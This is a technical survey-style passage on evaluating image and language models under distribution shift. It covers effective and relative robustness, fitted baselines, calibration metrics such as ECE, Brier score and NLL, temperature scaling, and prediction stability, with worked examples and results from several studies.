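Taori and colleagues compare a model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead us to expect. They write acc₁ for ordinary accuracy, acc₂ for shifted accuracy and β for the expected shifted accuracy, and define effective robustness, ρ (rho), as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A positive ρ means that model f does better on the shifted data than standard models with the same ordinary accuracy. The calculation of β has four steps:

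1. Measure acc₁ and acc₂ for many standard models, which here means models trained only on ImageNet's usual training photographs and without any robustness method.
2. Convert every accuracy x to logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). This rescales accuracies and has nothing to do with the logits that a classifier puts out.
3. Fit a straight line, logit(acc₂) = w · logit(acc₁) + b, to these models.
4. For a new model, read the expected value off the line and convert it back to an accuracy.

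The logit scale stretches both ends of the accuracy range. A step from 98% to 99%, which halves a model's errors, is about 17 times as long on this scale as a step from 50% to 51%, which hardly changes them. The scale also keeps every predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%. Taori and colleagues chose it mainly because it gave the best straight-line fits.

For example, an invented baseline with w = 1 and b = −0.5 subtracts 0.5 from the logarithm of x / (1 − x), the odds of a right answer. This multiplies the odds by about 0.61.

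- **Model A** has ordinary accuracy 0.80, so its odds are 4. They fall to 2.43, which is an accuracy of 0.708. Its actual shifted accuracy is 0.75, so ρ is +0.042, or 4.2 points.
- **Model B** has ordinary accuracy 0.90, so its odds are 9. They fall to 5.46, or 0.845. Its actual shifted accuracy is 0.76, so ρ is −0.085, or −8.5 points.

The expected drop is 9.2 points for a model like A and 5.5 for a model like B. On this baseline, a model's drop shrinks as its accuracy rises, even if it has no special robustness. Someone who compared only the drops would mistake this effect of accuracy for robustness.

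Model C, however, has the highest ρ of the three, at +10.2 points, because it scores 39% and the baseline predicts 28.8%.

### Relative robustness

To catch cases like Model C, Taori and colleagues add a second measure for judging a method. Relative robustness, τ (tau), is the change in shifted accuracy when somebody applies the method to a given model:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ is the same model with the method added. Suppose f lies on the invented baseline, with 80% ordinary accuracy and 70.8% shifted accuracy, and three methods change it as follows.

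| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 70% | 66% | +7.4 points | −4.8 points |
| Method 2 | 85% | 77% | −0.5 points | +6.2 points |
| Method 3 | 80% | 75% | +4.2 points | +4.2 points |

Method 1 has the highest ρ, but it makes more errors on both kinds of data. Method 2 helps, but only about as much as any other way of reaching 85% ordinary accuracy would, so there is no reason to call it a robustness method. Method 3 improves accuracy on the shifted data by more than better ordinary training would have. Taori and colleagues therefore want both numbers to be above zero.

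The problem with Method 1 occurs in practice. One of the tested models, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with defocus blur, classifies only 31.9% of ImageNet's clean test photographs correctly, yet its ρ on ImageNetV2 is +1.3 points. A far larger network trained on Instagram pictures has about the same ρ but classifies 85.4% of the clean photographs correctly.

### What 204 models showed in 2020

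Taori and colleagues sorted their 204 ImageNet models into 78 standard models, 86 that use a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. These published counts add up to 194, leaving ten models unaccounted for. Most of the 213 test conditions are corruptions, with 38 versions usually applied at five strengths each. Seven are natural shifts, and the rest include adversarial attacks and photographs redrawn in the style of paintings.

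For the natural shifts where the source of the images changed, ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. The usual measure of fit is r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. For two sets of single video frames it was 0.95 and 0.83. (Why the points should fall on a line at all, and when they don't, is a separate question.)

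Most of the robustness methods left models close to the line. The figures for several versions of ResNet-50 are typical.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under corruption | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 points |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 44.7% | −1.1 points |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 points |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.7 points |
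| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 points |
| Adversarial | 62.4% | 32.4% | +0.5 points |

CutMix pastes a patch of one training photograph into another. AugMix blends several altered copies of a photograph. DeepAugment makes altered copies by distorting the internal computations of a network that redraws images. Adversarial training trains the model on images altered to mislead it.

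DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy under corruption by almost 17 points but adds almost nothing on ImageNetV2. Small differences in the last column mean little. Four ResNet-50s with ordinary training have ρ values from −0.8 to +0.3, so the details of a training run can move ρ by a point without any robustness method. The standard error is also roughly half a point for a model that gets about 65% of ImageNetV2's 10,000 photographs right.

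The renditions in ImageNet-R gave a different result. DeepAugment with AugMix reached a ρ of 10.2 points in a ResNet-50 and 11.2 in a larger network, ResNeXt-101. Two other methods also did well there:

- An adversarially trained model with built-in denoising had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7.
- A model trained with AdvProp, which mixes adversarial and ordinary images, had a ρ of 7.5 points. It was right on 57.8% of the images, the highest accuracy of any model without extra training data.

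These gains are much too large to be noise. They may arise because all of these methods disturb fine detail in the training images, which could push a model to rely on shape rather than texture. That would help with renditions, which often lack the surface texture of the real object. This is only a guess, since Taori and colleagues leave open why adversarial training helps on ImageNet-R. The benefit did not carry over to new photographs. DeepAugment brought no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

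There were smaller exceptions on frames from YouTube videos. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed photographs gave a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3 points on these frames, but a ρ of −0.2 points on ImageNetV2. The fit is loosest on the YouTube frames (r² of 0.83), so a ρ of a few points is weaker evidence there. However, τ doesn't depend on the fit, and it was also positive. The model may have done better on these frames simply because compressed video looks more like the JPEG images it trained on.

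In the 2020 results, several robustness methods worked on a shift that resembled what they had prepared the model for, but none worked on all the natural shifts. Training on much more data came closest, though the gains were mostly small and some models trained this way showed none. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, and none was trained on paired images and text as CLIP was.

### How much depends on the baseline

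Effective robustness is a model's distance from a fitted line, so it changes when the line does. Taori and colleagues fit the line to standard ImageNet models, which works as long as the models being compared have similar training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where the training data differ.

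One study used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set to compare models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images. At the same accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2 than the ImageNet models, and so seemed more robust. When ordinary accuracy was measured on held-out YFCC images instead, the order reversed. A model tends to score low on an ordinary test set that doesn't match its training data. The line fitted to predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy then gives a low prediction, which the model easily beats.

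Shi and colleagues' solution is to use both ordinary test sets at once. Instead of a line they fit a plane:

logit(expected acc₂) = w₁ · logit(accuracy on the first set) + w₂ · logit(accuracy on the second set) + b

They did the same for LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. With ImageNet as the only ordinary test set, the average ρ over four shifted sets was +6.0 points for the LAION models and −5.1 for the ImageNet models. With two ordinary test sets, both averages were about zero, and the share of variation the fit accounted for on ImageNet-R rose from 0.22 to 0.98.

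The negative figure for the ImageNet models depends heavily on the choice of baseline models. Shi and colleagues fitted one line to all the models together, so it ran between the two groups. A line fitted to the ImageNet models alone, as Taori and colleagues would draw it, would have given those models figures near zero and the LAION models even higher figures than they had.

A fit with two inputs always matches the fitted models at least as well as a fit with one, so the better match is weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence comes from models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, average ρ fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. The method requires knowing each model's training data, so it can't be applied directly to models whose training data is private.

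A measure based on a line also needs data that follow one. On ImageNet-A, the trend bends sharply at the ResNet-50, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the models below and above that point separately. Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out, and they suggest calculating effective robustness only when the fit meets a minimum quality. That seems right, because if the line misses typical models by nine points, as theirs did on ImageNet-R with one ordinary test set, a ρ of five points could come from the poor fit rather than from robustness.

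### One name for several measures

Researchers calculate effective robustness in different ways. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) averages a model's accuracy over several shifted sets before fitting the line. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) replaces the logit with the probit, a similar scale based on the normal distribution, and fits the line to models trained from scratch on the dataset in question. The methods share the same basic idea, but their results are not interchangeable.

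Ponnock (2026) departs further in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defining "effective robustness" as the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy. Ponnock trained small image classifiers to copy another model's attention maps, which record the parts of a picture that model draws on. Training runs that stopped later had a higher ratio, with a correlation of +0.98 over 15 runs. When Ponnock recalculated the result as a distance from a fitted line, the correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models defined the line.

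A model's ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy can rise while ρ falls. On the invented baseline from before, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy has 70.8% shifted accuracy, a ratio of 0.885. If further training raises these accuracies to 90% and 83%, the ratio rises to 0.922. But the baseline now predicts 84.5% shifted accuracy, so ρ falls from zero to −1.5 points. The model improved on the shifted data, though by less than the baseline predicts from its gain in ordinary accuracy.

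Ponnock states the difference in definition and bases the main conclusions on models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy, which rank in the same order on both measures. The recalculation is limited because it fits lines to at most 24 models, whose ordinary accuracies all lie between 82% and 89%. Still, readers need to check how a paper calculates "effective robustness" before comparing its figures with those from other papers.

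### The case for reporting plain accuracy

A classifier's users see whether its answers are right, not how far it lies from the line that defines ρ. In the opening example, Model B has a ρ of −8.5 points and Model A has +4.2, but B is more accurate on both test sets. B will therefore make fewer errors than A on any mixture of these ordinary and shifted photographs, so it is the better choice for someone who expects data like these and is choosing between the two finished models.

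Hendrycks and Dietterich's basic definition of corruption robustness supports this view. It is the average accuracy on corrupted inputs, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the world, and it does not subtract ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-C approximates this average with equal weights, but anyone who knows their own conditions can choose more accurate ones. If a camera's images are foggy on 30% of days and very noisy on 1%, accuracy in fog should count 30 times as much as accuracy under heavy noise.

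The main argument against relying on plain accuracy is that the real shift may be harsher than the tested one. B loses accuracy almost three times as fast as A. If each model's accuracy kept falling at its own rate, a shift only 20% stronger would put A ahead, 74.0% to 73.2%. Accuracy may not fall in a straight line, so this is a reason to test B on harder data before choosing it rather than to choose A straight away.

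Plain accuracy can mislead researchers who develop methods, because they need to know how much a method itself contributes. The AdvProp model with the highest ImageNet-R accuracy among those without extra data was built on EfficientNet, which already had high ordinary accuracy. The denoising model's ρ was three times the AdvProp model's. A team that looked only at accuracy could credit AdvProp with accuracy that came partly from EfficientNet.

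Papers can report ordinary and shifted accuracy for every model and dataset, with matched classes, so that readers can calculate the drop and the ratio themselves. Readers can also calculate ρ if the table includes enough standard models to fit a line. If a paper reports only ρ, they can't recover the two accuracies.

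## How is uncertainty measured, and does calibration survive a shift?

Accuracy on shifted data shows how many of a model's answers are wrong, but not which ones. A hospital that sends only the doubtful scans to a doctor needs to find the likely errors, and for that it relies on the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right:

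P(the answer is right | confidence = c) = c, for every c

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) calls this top-label calibration, because it concerns only the class the model predicts. Full calibration covers every probability in the output. If a model gives fox a probability of 0.3 on many pictures, 30% of them should show a fox, even if the model predicts cat each time.

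### Expected calibration error

Few answers in a test have exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort them into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers on an ordinary test set and 100 on a shifted one, with the same confidence on both.

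| Confidence | Answers | Right on ordinary data | Right on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 (85%) | 36 (60%) |
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 (55%) | 14 (35%) |

On the ordinary data the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. On the shifted data they are 0.35 and 0.25, so ECE is 0.31. Accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.50 while average confidence stayed at 0.81. If confidence had fallen by as much as accuracy in each bin, ECE would have stayed at 0.08, so a model can lose accuracy under a shift without becoming less calibrated.

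### Weaknesses of ECE

The choice of bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.85, of which 47 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.95, of which 43 are right. It is underconfident by nine points in the first group and overconfident by nine points in the second. With one bin per group, ECE is 0.09. A single bin from 0.8 to 1 gives an ECE of 0, because average confidence is 0.90 and 90 of the 100 answers are right.

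Small bins cause the opposite problem. Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy in a small bin will differ slightly from its confidence by chance. These gaps don't cancel, because ECE ignores their sign. If the 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-A are split into 100 equal bins, each bin holds 75. A perfectly calibrated model with confidence near 0.5 throughout would then have a measured ECE of about 0.046. With 400 photographs per bin, it would be about 0.02.

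Minderer and colleagues show that this upward bias also depends on the model's accuracy. Within one family of ResNets, ECE either rose or fell as the models became more accurate, depending on the number of bins. If two papers use different bins, a difference of a point or two in ECE may therefore not reflect a real difference in calibration.

ECE also leaves out the probabilities below the top one. A model that gives cat 0.66, dog 0.24 and fox 0.10 scores the same as one that gives cat 0.66, dog 0.02 and fox 0.32. The difference matters to a doctor who wants to rule out the second most likely disease.

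Finally, a useless model can get a perfect ECE. Suppose 75% of visitors to a website ignore an advertisement, and a model predicts "no click" with confidence 0.75 for every visitor. Its ECE is 0, although its predictions don't distinguish visitors who click from those who don't. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason not to rely on ECE alone. For the same reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers, uses the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood as its primary measures and ECE as a secondary one.

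### The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood

For one picture, the Brier score is the squared difference between each probability and the truth, added up over the classes. The truth is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability of the correct class:

Brier score = Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

NLL = −ln p(correct class)

Evaluators average the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over the test set, and lower is better for both. Suppose a classifier assigns a picture probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox. If the picture shows a cat, the Brier score is 0.34² + 0.24² + 0.10² = 0.18 and the NLL is 0.42. If it shows a dog, the Brier score is 1.02 and the NLL is 1.43.

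Some papers divide the Brier score by the number of classes. Ovadia and colleagues' formula does this, but their ImageNet scores of around 0.7 must be undivided, because the divided score can't exceed 0.002 with 1,000 classes.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no event the proof is short. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the probability that the model reports. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so its expected value is

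q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can change only the first term, which is zero when p = q. With q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.25 for a prediction of 0.9. The expected NLL, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q. In the same example, it is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.76 for a prediction of 0.9.

The Brier score and NLL differ mostly in how they treat confident errors. If an event happens after a model gave it a probability of 0.01, the squared error is 0.98 and the NLL is 4.6. At a probability of 0.0001, the squared error barely changes but the NLL doubles to 9.2. Ovadia and colleagues therefore warn that NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities, and that the Brier score is insensitive to how well a model predicts rare events.

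### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score splits into three terms, which show why a shift made it worse. The split is easiest to see for the yes-or-no question of whether an answer is right. If a is the model's overall accuracy, then

Brier score = a(1 − a) − resolution + calibration term

The first term depends only on accuracy and is largest when accuracy is 50%. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each bin is from overall accuracy, so it is high when confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The calibration term is like ECE but with squared gaps. The table shows this split for the 200 answers from before and for a model that gives the same answers but always reports a confidence of 0.73.

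| | a(1 − a) | Resolution | Calibration term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.1971 | 0.0216 | 0.0070 | 0.1825 |
| Ordinary data, always 0.73 | 0.1971 | 0 | 0 | 0.1971 |
| Shifted data | 0.2500 | 0.0150 | 0.0985 | 0.3335 |
| Shifted data, always 0.73 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.0529 | 0.3029 |

The first model has the better Brier score on ordinary data, although its ECE is 0.08 and the constant model's is 0. On shifted data the constant model has the better score because its confidence is less inflated. The first model's confidence still separates better answers from worse ones under the shift, and more than half of the rise in its Brier score comes from the calibration term. Correcting the confidence in each bin, using labelled shifted data, could remove that part. Ovadia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they shifted ad-click data, where most of the rise in the Brier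 score came from worse calibration.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. On ordinary data, the example model has 60% coverage and 15% risk at a threshold of 0.9, compared with 27% risk when it answers every case. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage across all thresholds. The curve is flat if confidence is unrelated to whether the answers are right.

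The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration but leave the curve unchanged, so a good curve is not evidence of good calibration. Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold in advance. An operator who accepts 15% risk and sets the threshold at 0.9 will get 40% risk on the shifted data. Coverage is still 60%, so the operator can't detect the problem from coverage.

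Ovadia and colleagues plotted accuracy and the number of examples above each confidence threshold, which gives much the same information. One test mixed genetic sequences from ten known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Among examples with a confidence of at least 0.9, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Any prediction for a sequence from an unknown class is wrong, so this test partly measures out-of-distribution detection.

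For some users, accuracy matters more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks from the same family, one with an error rate eight points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. They assigned a penalty to each error and a smaller one to each case the network declined to classify. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as it declined no more than 70% of cases, and other pairs of models gave the same result. The gap in calibration was small, though, and shifts can produce much larger ones.

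### When likelihood and accuracy disagree

Researchers often compare language models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average NLL, so it ranks models in the same order as NLL. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, examine when this order differs from the order by accuracy. They start with a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always has the same confidence c:

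average NLL = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

For example, a model with 70% accuracy and a confidence of 0.70 has an NLL of 0.61. A second model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has an NLL of 0.93, because each of its errors has a loss of 4.6. The second model is more accurate but ranks lower on NLL, and it would need about 87% accuracy to match the first model's score.

NLL can also improve when a model becomes less accurate. An underconfident model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has an NLL of 0.55. If its confidence rises to 0.8, its accuracy can fall to about 76% before its NLL exceeds 0.55.

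To see how often such reversals happen, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to detect whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps, saved it every 100 steps, and tested each saved version on new strings.

On strings of ordinary length, versions with lower NLL strongly tended to be more accurate (the correlation was −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive. The most accurate version on these long strings was also one of the most confident and had one of the worst NLLs, so choosing a version by its NLL on them would have missed it.

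All of this evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task, so it shows that rankings by NLL and by accuracy can differ under a shift, but not how often they do. NLL is still a reasonable score, because it penalises confident models that are often wrong, and such models do give poor probabilities. But someone who will use only the answers should choose by accuracy where labels are available.

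Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 bits and gets one wrong, giving the correct bit a probability of 0.001. If it copies the other 999 correctly and is nearly certain of them, its average NLL is only about 0.007, even though the copy as a whole is wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of Transformers, any model that confidently copies some infinite sequence must make errors on other strings that barely raise its average NLL.

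### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled data not used in training. With T = 2, the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, and the probability of cat falls from 0.66 to 0.50. Like doubling the logits, this leaves accuracy unchanged.

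The 200 answers from before show what this can and can't do, if we assume that there are only two classes.

| Temperature | The two confidence levels | ECE on ordinary data | ECE on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 1.7 | 0.85 and 0.56 | below 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.73 and 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A temperature of 1.7 removes almost all of the calibration error on ordinary data but only a quarter of it on shifted data. The developers measured the model's overconfidence on ordinary data, and the model is more overconfident on shifted data. A temperature of 3 does better on the shifted data but makes the model underconfident on ordinary data. Choosing between the two temperatures requires knowing how much of the future data will be shifted.

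### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under shift. Their data included images, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of whether people clicked on an advertisement. For the main image tests, they trained ResNets on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested each network on images with 16 types of corruption, each at five strengths.

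Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruptions became stronger. The table shows how ECE varied across all the corrupted versions of ImageNet.

| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
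| Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Dropout runs the same network many times, with different random parts switched off each time, and averages the results. An ensemble averages the probabilities of networks trained from different random starting points. If one network gives cat 0.9 and another gives dog 0.9, the average for each is at most 0.5. Networks' predictions probably differ more often on unfamiliar pictures, which would explain why the ensemble was the best calibrated under strong corruption.

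Temperature scaling still improved on the unscaled network, but under strong corruption it did much worse than the ensemble. Dropout had less than half the unscaled network's median ECE but a worse Brier score, so ECE alone would have made dropout look better than it was.

On the advertising data, the researchers created a shift by replacing some categories with random ones. Temperature scaling made the results worse, raising median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391. About a quarter of the records were clicks, so a model that always predicted that share would have had a Brier score of about 0.375. Under a typical shift, the network scored slightly worse than this both with and without temperature scaling. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, at 0.366, but its ECE was no better than the ordinary network's.

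An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation to run as a single network, but an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, because CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption than the originals.

These networks are old, and some later ones have stayed better calibrated under shift. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. Two designs that don't use convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly than that of the other families as corruption increased. In most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary photographs but better calibrated under strong corruption.

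### Natural shifts on eight tasks

Corruptions are a narrow kind of shift, so *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tests calibration on natural shifts. Half of its eight tasks are medical.

| Task | Classes | What changes in the shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | The subtypes within each class |
| Entity30 | 30 | The subtypes within each class |
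| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 182 | The locations, and how common each animal is |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs give way to clip art, infographics, paintings and drawings |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 2 | The hospital and its way of staining the tissue |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | The scanner |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | The scanner, the patients and how common disease is |
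| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | The equipment, the country and how common each grade is |

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models. For 240 of them, they combined six network designs with five training methods on each of the eight tasks. The other 180 started from foundation models such as CLIP, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. They applied ten methods of correcting the models' probabilities after training.

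Models that started from a foundation model were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. The Brier score improved partly because accuracy rose, but ECE improved too. In a separate test, the gain came from pretraining, not network size.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Minderer and colleagues, who found that increasing the amount of earlier training hardly changed calibration. In one of their networks, ECE stayed between 0.018 and 0.019 whether the earlier training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. They measured this on ordinary photographs, and all of their networks had trained on at least ImageNet's million-odd images, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared broad earlier training with none, on shifted data.

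Averaging three models in an ensemble improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted data, whichever correction was used. On shifted data, correcting each model before averaging worked better than correcting the average. On ordinary data, correcting the average worked better for five of the eight tasks. Ensembles of models that started from foundation models gave the best results overall.

**Unrelated images.** For single models, the most effective step was adding photographs of textures to the data used for the correction. These photographs have nothing to do with the task, so the researchers labelled each one as equally likely to belong to any class. With the textures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifts. This worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures.

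The trick probably works because fitting heavily penalizes confident predictions on texture photographs, which raises the temperature, as in the last row of the temperature table. The higher temperature makes the model less confident in all its predictions, which helps under a shift, where most models are overconfident. This would also explain why the trick often backfired in ensembles, since averaging has already lowered their confidence.

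**Training methods.** For developers who can't correct a model's probabilities after training, the best choice was to combine label smoothing with entropy regularisation. Label smoothing slightly lowers the target for the correct class, for example from 1 to 0.9625 in a four-class task. Entropy regularisation rewards a model for spreading its probabilities across classes. Among models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and it halved ECE on Living17 and Entity30. After correction, the training method made no consistent difference.

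Better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on ordinary data. This trade-off appeared on five of the eight tasks and was strongest with the texture photographs. A clinic whose patients and scanners rarely change could get less reliable probabilities on most days and more reliable ones only on the few days when its data shift.

The evidence for foundation models and ensembles is strong, because the results agree across very different tasks. The evidence for the texture photographs is a little weaker. The best number of photographs varied by task, and Roschewitz and colleagues chose about 10% of the calibration set after comparing results that included those on the shifted test sets. A developer without shifted data can't check whether 10% is right for a new task.

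An earlier method, from *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021), corrupts the calibration images at several strengths and fits a temperature to each version. For a new, unlabelled test set, it uses the temperature from the version on which the model's average confidence is most similar. This works only if the shift lowers confidence. In the example with 200 answers, average confidence is 0.81 on both test sets, so the method would choose a temperature suited to ordinary data for both.

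### CLIP and adaptation

Researchers disagree about how well calibrated CLIP is when it classifies images without further training. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy, while the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) cites work that found it miscalibrated. Newer results suggest that its calibration depends on the dataset. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 2.0% for one version of CLIP on ImageNet, 3.1% on ImageNetV2 and 8.3% on ImageNet-A.

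Adapting CLIP to the test images, which a standard robustness benchmark rules out, makes its confidence much less reliable. Jiang and colleagues tested five adaptation methods and their own fix for this problem on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Average ECE after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2% | 5.0% | – |
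| TDA | 58.5% | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| TPT | 59.8% | 12.1% | 5.6% |
| TPS | 63.2% | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| DPE | 63.9% | 22.4% | 6.7% |
| DLAE | 64.1% | 21.5% | 6.7% |

Much of the damage to calibration occurs on images where adaptation doesn't change the predicted label. On ImageNet-A, four of the methods kept CLIP's original label for 61% to 90% of the images. Accuracy on those images couldn't change, yet average confidence rose by 9 to 30 points.

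The repair raises the temperature for each picture until the probabilities are as spread out as they were before adaptation. On average, it improved calibration more than ordinary temperature scaling did for every adaptation method, although the researchers were testing their own idea. Even after the repair, the adapted models were less well calibrated on average than CLIP without adaptation. The repair can also worsen calibration where CLIP was underconfident before adaptation. On a set of everyday objects, adaptation with DPE had cut ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%, and the repair raised it to 5.4%.

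Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled images carries a similar risk. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can make the model's confidence a poorer match for its accuracy, particularly on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. This is compatible with Roschewitz and colleagues' result, because they compared fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch, not with the original CLIP.

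### Language and video models

Corrections for language models also carry over only partly to new data. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a correction on one set of questions and applies it to another. ECE fell by an average of 13.9 points, but the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as before. The gains were weaker when one of the sets was PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

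The best calibration method on ordinary data may not be the best under a shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates models on some languages and tests them on others. Its main method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own answer probabilities. A variant with a low ECE on ordinary data did worse than the main method under every type of shift, and worse than the models' own probabilities when the shift was between sets of mathematics problems.

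A method can be better calibrated than another but worse at detecting errors. *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models on mathematics problems to state their confidence more accurately, and this training also improved their calibration on two sets of general questions. Rival methods were sometimes slightly better at predicting which answers would be wrong, but their calibration was worse.

A threshold chosen on familiar data can fail badly on new data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses a small classifier to judge whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. With the old threshold, only 13.8% of its judgements there were right. A threshold chosen on the new data raised that to 86.8%, so the classifier's scores were still informative.

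A few labels from the new data can be enough to reset a threshold. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a threshold determines which questions small language models answer, and it is set to keep their expected error rate below a target. When the threshold was set on the easier of two datasets and used on the harder one, two of the three models made several times as many errors as the target allowed. The third, whose accuracy was similar on both datasets, stayed close to the target. Resetting the threshold with 25 labelled questions from the new dataset brought errors back under control in every case, though the models then answered fewer questions.

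## How is the stability of predictions measured?

A classifier can be accurate and well calibrated on unrelated photographs and still change its answer when an image shifts by a few pixels. Stability metrics measure how often this happens. The simplest is the share of inputs for which a model gives the same label before and after a small alteration. It doesn't require correct labels, so an operator can calculate it on unlabelled pictures from everyday use.

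Stability alone is weak evidence of a model's quality. A model that labels every picture "goldfish" is perfectly stable, but it is right about only 0.1% of ImageNet's test photographs. A less extreme model can also be consistently wrong, for example by labeling a dachshund as a beagle throughout a video.

### Flip probability on ImageNet-P

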